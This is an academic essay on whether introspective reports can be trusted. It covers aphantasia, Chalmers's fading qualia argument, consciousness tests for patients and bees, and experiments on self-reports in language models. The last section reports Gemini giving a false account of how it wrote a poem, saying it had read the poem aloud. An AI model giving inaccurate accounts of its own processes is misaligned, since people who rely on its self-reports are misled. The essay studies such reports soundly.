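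Spener's method also shows where to stop trusting introspection. Choosing well among three sizes of pizza only requires you to distinguish three levels of hunger, so it isn't evidence that you could distinguish twenty. Similarly, you can focus binoculars without having any opinion about how wide an area of your vision is sharp. She concludes that introspection is good at "middle-of-the-road" judgements, such as "I have a headache" or "I'm not seeing things clearly". These contain more detail than "I am having some experience" but much less than the claims philosophers dispute. The list can also change, because psychologists have found that people misjudge some of their abilities, such as how accurately they can testify about what they saw.

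One could object that the birdwatcher is judging the image in the lenses, not her experience, since children can focus binoculars without thinking about experience. Spener expects some people to reject some of her examples, but needs only a few to work. A more serious problem is that success at a task may confirm only that a judgement tracks a state of the body. The right-sized pizza matches the body's need for food, and a machine with a gauge on its fuel tank could order the right amount of fuel without feeling anything. Spener's method can't show that feelings exist, but if we already accept that people have experiences and that hunger usually feels like something, it can show how finely they distinguish their feelings.

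The method helps somewhat with judgements about animals, because a vet who mistakes fear for calm is likely to be bitten. But a mason who believes that stones have bare experience will build the same wall as one who doesn't, so no task would reveal which of them is wrong.

### How one person's report can be wrong

Researchers would also like to correct a particular introspective report when it conflicts with other measurements. Mckilliam describes two worries about this. One is that researchers can't use a measurement to overrule introspection if they first relied on introspection to justify that measurement. The other is that choosing between a conflicting report and measurement is arbitrary, like choosing between two equally reliable friends who disagree about whether it is raining.

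His answer to both comes from the history of temperature. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot and cold. Suppose two buckets of water feel different but the thermometer gives the same reading for both. It would be a remarkable coincidence if thermometer readings and skin sensations matched so often without responding to the same thing. If nobody can find a fault in the thermometer, the best explanation is that the sensation was inaccurate this time.

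Mckilliam applies this to mental imagery. Most people say that when they imagine their house they have something like a faint visual experience, but some, called aphantasics, say they have none. Psychologists used to doubt that such reports meant much, but they have since found physical effects that go with them. If you show a person's left eye green lines and her right eye red ones, she sees the two patterns alternately. If she imagines green beforehand, she is more likely to see green first. In 2018 Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson found almost no such effect in aphantasics. Their research group also found that aphantasics sweat less than other people when reading frightening stories, and that their pupils don't respond when they try to imagine something bright. But the findings don't all agree. One group who reported very weak imagery took longer to rotate a shape in their minds the further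 it had to turn, as people with vivid imagery do.

Suppose a man says he has vivid imagery but shows none of the three effects. As an invented example, assume each effect appears in 80% of people who have imagery and 10% of people who don't, and that the effects are independent within each group. The chance of finding none is $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, if he has imagery and $0.9^3$, or about 73%, if he doesn't. Someone who was 95% confident in his report should lower that confidence to about 17%.

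But the 80% and the 10% would have to come from what other people report about their imagery. This method uses the majority to correct the minority, so it can't detect an error that everyone makes. If everyone exaggerated the vividness of their imagery to the same degree, the correlations would be the same. Illusionists think belief in phenomenal consciousness is an error of this kind.

The opposite case, a woman who says she has no imagery but shows all three effects, is harder. She may be wrong, or her imagery may be unconscious. Mckilliam suggests looking for a third group, whose brains and behaviour differ both from aphantasics' and from everyone else's. If there is no such group, the simplest explanation is that she is mistaken. If she belongs to one, she is probably right. This second inference is less convincing, because people with conscious imagery they couldn't report might also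 form a third group, and the dispute about Sperling's letters would start again.

### Joe at the basketball game

Arguments about other systems often assume that introspection is accurate. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) argues that experience depends on how a system's parts interact, not on what they are made of. He imagines replacing a person's neurons one by one with silicon chips that do the same job.

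1. Suppose that the final, all-silicon copy has no experience.
2. Every system along the way has the same organisation as the original person, so they all behave alike and make the same claims about their experience.
3. Experience must therefore either disappear suddenly at some point or fade gradually.
4. If it disappears suddenly, replacing one neuron can eliminate a whole field of experience. No known law of nature has a break like that.
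5. If it fades, somewhere in the middle is a system that Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game, Joe says that he sees bright red uniforms and has a throbbing headache, but he experiences only pale pink and a slight twinge.
6. Joe reasons as well as the original person. It is very implausible that someone so rational could be so wrong about his own experience.
7. So the silicon copy probably has experience after all, and its experience never faded.

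The philosopher John Searle suggested that such a person might know he was going blind while hearing his own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." Chalmers replies that this new belief would need some basis in the person's brain, but that the replacement leaves the brain's organisation unchanged.

The argument depends on step 6. Some blind patients with brain damage insist that they can see, but Chalmers sets them aside because their reasoning is impaired. He can't set healthy people aside for that reason when they misjudge how much of a desk looks sharp. However, their mistake is much smaller than Joe's. Joe misjudges an intense colour in the middle of his vision and the strength of a headache, and people seem to get judgements of those kinds right.

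If a rational person could be as wrong as Joe, the argument would be weaker, but it would still limit what someone can believe about the copy. The copy can lack experience only if sudden disappearance or a case like Joe's is possible. Someone who gives the first a 3% chance and the second a 7% chance can therefore be at most 10% confident that the copy lacks experience. If evidence about introspection leads her to raise the 7% to 27%, the limit rises to 30%.

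A critic can also question step 6 because everyone whose introspection psychologists have studied has a brain made of neurons. If experience requires neurons, the chips preserve Joe's reports but not his experience. In that case, the good record of all-neuron people's introspection is little evidence that Joe's reports are accurate.

Joe is right about the most secure introspective judgement, that he is having some experience. That doesn't help Chalmers either, because he needs Joe's middle-of-the-road judgements, such as "this headache is throbbing", to be reliable. Those judgements would count as reliable under Spener's method, because Joe focuses binoculars and orders pizza as successfully as the original person did. So if someone like Joe is possible, a person can pass every practical test of introspection and still be badly wrong about what he feels.

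Chalmers thinks his second argument is stronger. In it, surgeons give a person a silicon backup for part of his brain, with a switch between the two. If silicon produced different experiences, flipping the switch could change his experience of an apple from red to blue while he was looking straight at it, and he wouldn't notice. Kennaway couldn't say exactly when his experience changed from red to blue, but this person would miss the change altogether. People miss colour changes that are slow or far from where they are looking, but this one would be sudden and right where he was looking. The same critic can reply that noticing depends on the brain's organisation, which the switch leaves unchanged.

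Neither argument gives any reason to think rocks have experience, because both compare systems with the same organisation. If we turned a person into a rock one molecule at a time, his abilities would fade along with his experience, as they do when someone falls asleep, so he would never be rational yet badly wrong about what he was experiencing. The conclusion may not even extend to silicon in practice. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle is compatible with every conscious system having neurons, if the laws of nature prevent other materials from having the right organisation.

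### A patient, a bee and a rock

Chemists learned what gold is by starting with samples that people already called gold, finding what those samples had in common, and rejecting some as fool's gold. Bayne and Shea explore a similar strategy for consciousness in *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds*. Researchers begin with everyday signs that a person is conscious, such as what she says and does on purpose. They look for other features that reliably go with those signs, and infer that some underlying kind of process explains why the features occur together. They can then use the features as tests where the everyday signs are missing, and revise their first judgements if the results require it. Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024) call such tests "C-tests" in *Animals and the iterative natural kind strategy*.

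The strategy is easiest to apply to a patient who is awake but doesn't respond to anyone. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues asked such a patient to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her house. Her brain scans showed different activity for the two tasks, similar to that of healthy volunteers. Shea and Bayne, in *The Vegetative State and the Science of Consciousness*, call this the standard approach, because it looks in the brain for the abilities that people normally show in their behaviour. They think results like this suggest, but don't prove, that some patients are conscious.

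Testing for more features can strengthen the case that a patient is conscious. Suppose doctors start out 10% confident that a patient is conscious, and a test is positive for 90% of conscious people and 10% of unconscious people. A positive result would raise their confidence to 50%, and a positive result on a second, independent test with the same accuracy would raise it to 90%. The magnetic pulse that Tononi and Koch describe might provide the second test, since it doesn't require the patient to understand anything. A second test would add less if it responded to the same feature of the brain as the first.

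A bee is a harder case because it has no cortex and can't follow instructions to imagine tennis. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has suggested looking for abilities that conscious perception seems to make possible in humans, such as learning to link two events separated by a short gap. Researchers could then test whether bees have several of these abilities and lose them all together when a stimulus is too brief or too well masked. That would be some evidence that bees have a similar underlying process, though the case would be weaker if the abilities came and went separately. Nobody knows how much of the human pattern is essential to consciousness, because humans normally have all of it. Simon Brown and colleagues urged researchers to include animals when they test the boundaries of consciousness, and Bayne and colleagues replied that they weren't sure how far the two groups disagreed.

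A rock has none of these features, which is strong evidence that it has nothing like human experience. But their absence, like the rock's mindless appearance, is no evidence against bare experience, because a rock with bare experience would lack them too.

The natural-kind strategy also can't test whether rocks have bare experience. To find out which features go with experience, researchers compare cases with and without it, such as people who are awake and people under anaesthetic. If everything had bare experience, both groups would have it, and the researchers would only have found what goes with *richer* experience. Similarly, a physicist could compare objects to learn what makes some heavier than others, but she would never find one without mass to include in the comparison. The strategy can still correct judgements about patients and perhaps bees.

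A supporter of the strategy can reply that once an underlying process explains all the known cases, we have no reason to suppose that experience also occurs without it. This appeal to simplicity is reasonable, but it doesn't correct the intuition about rocks or confirm it with new observations.

### Assuming that all animals are conscious

The philosopher Kristin Andrews proposes that researchers stop asking which animals are conscious, assume that all of them are, and study how their consciousness works and varies. Scientists already treat humans this way, since nobody makes volunteers prove they are conscious before an experiment. Starting from a wider range of animals might stop researchers from mistaking a peculiarity of human brains for something that all consciousness requires.

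Research that assumes an animal is conscious can't show that it is. If a scientist assumes that worms feel something and finds out which chemicals they avoid, she has learned about worms but not whether they feel anything. Still, the assumption gives her experiments to do. Assuming that rocks are conscious wouldn't give her any, because a rock does nothing that consciousness could help explain. That assumption is a poor starting point for research, though it could still be true.

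Another philosopher, Tom McClelland, recommends agnosticism about whether artificial systems could be conscious. Scientists have learned about consciousness by studying living organisms, and he thinks we can't infer from this evidence whether a system without a living body could be conscious. In his view, people who say that consciousness requires biology and people who say that the right functions are enough both go beyond the evidence.

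No study of organisms shows that rocks lack bare experience, so the same reasoning may support agnosticism about rocks. An agnostic in this sense thinks the evidence doesn't settle the question, but can still think one answer much more likely. Some artificial systems share striking features with conscious organisms, such as the use of language, which give people a reason to take the question of machine consciousness seriously. A rock shares none of these features, so an agnostic about machines could consistently think conscious rocks very unlikely.

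### Putting a word into a language model

Researchers can check a language model's reports about itself against its internal states much more directly than they can check a person's. A language model computes its answers using long lists of numbers, called activations, which researchers can record and change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the Anthropic researcher Lindsey (2026) used this access to test Anthropic's Claude models.

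For each of 50 words, he recorded a model's activations when he asked it to talk about that word, then subtracted its average activations for other words to get a pattern that represented the word's meaning. He then told the model that researchers might insert a "thought" into its processing, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it detected a thought before mentioning the word, and then identified the word correctly. This was meant to exclude cases where the model worked out the answer by reading its own output.

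The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded about 20% of the time under the best conditions. With nothing inserted, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. With words inserted, Opus 4.1 still correctly answered no to unrelated questions, so the insertion hadn't simply made it more inclined to say yes. Some versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests gave many false alarms, and models that had only been pretrained succeeded no more often than they gave false alarms.

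These figures make a correct report much more informative than a denial. With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%, so a correct report is at least six or seven times as likely when a word has been inserted as when it hasn't. The absence of a correct report is about 0.8 times as likely with an inserted word as without one, so it is close to no evidence. In one failed trial where the inserted word was "ocean", the model reported detecting nothing and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The word influenced the answer but wasn't included in the report, which is a clear example of an incomplete self-model.

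When the model correctly identified a word, it often added that the thought felt intense or out of place, but Lindsey warns that it may have invented these details. The situation was also artificial. When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, it answered yes in 42% of trials with an inserted word, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested that it had recognised what was happening.

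In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) use a looser definition: a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. They asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe how it wrote it. Gemini said it had read the poem aloud several times, which it couldn't have done. Comșa and Shanahan think it was imitating what human writers say about their work.

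Comșa and Shanahan then asked another version of Gemini whether its "temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, was high or low. With the setting low, the model correctly answered "low", citing how consistent and focused its recent answers had been. With the setting high, it answered the same question incorrectly. Comșa and Shanahan count a correct estimate as a minimal case of introspection, because the setting affects the text and the text affects the estimate. Lindsey's definition excludes it for the same reason, since the model is reading its own output. Similarly, a person might conclude that she must be angry because she hears herself shouting.

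Both experiments measure whether a model's reports match its internal states, but not whether those states involve experience. Lindsey says he doesn't try to answer that question, and Comșa and Shanahan presume that the model estimating its temperature has no experience. A car's computer can also report accurately that the engine is hot. If models learned to identify every inserted word, we would know that they had much better self-models, but we would need a further reason to think that their internal states feel like anything. Chalmers's argument doesn't supply one, because it covers only systems organised like a being that we already know is conscious.
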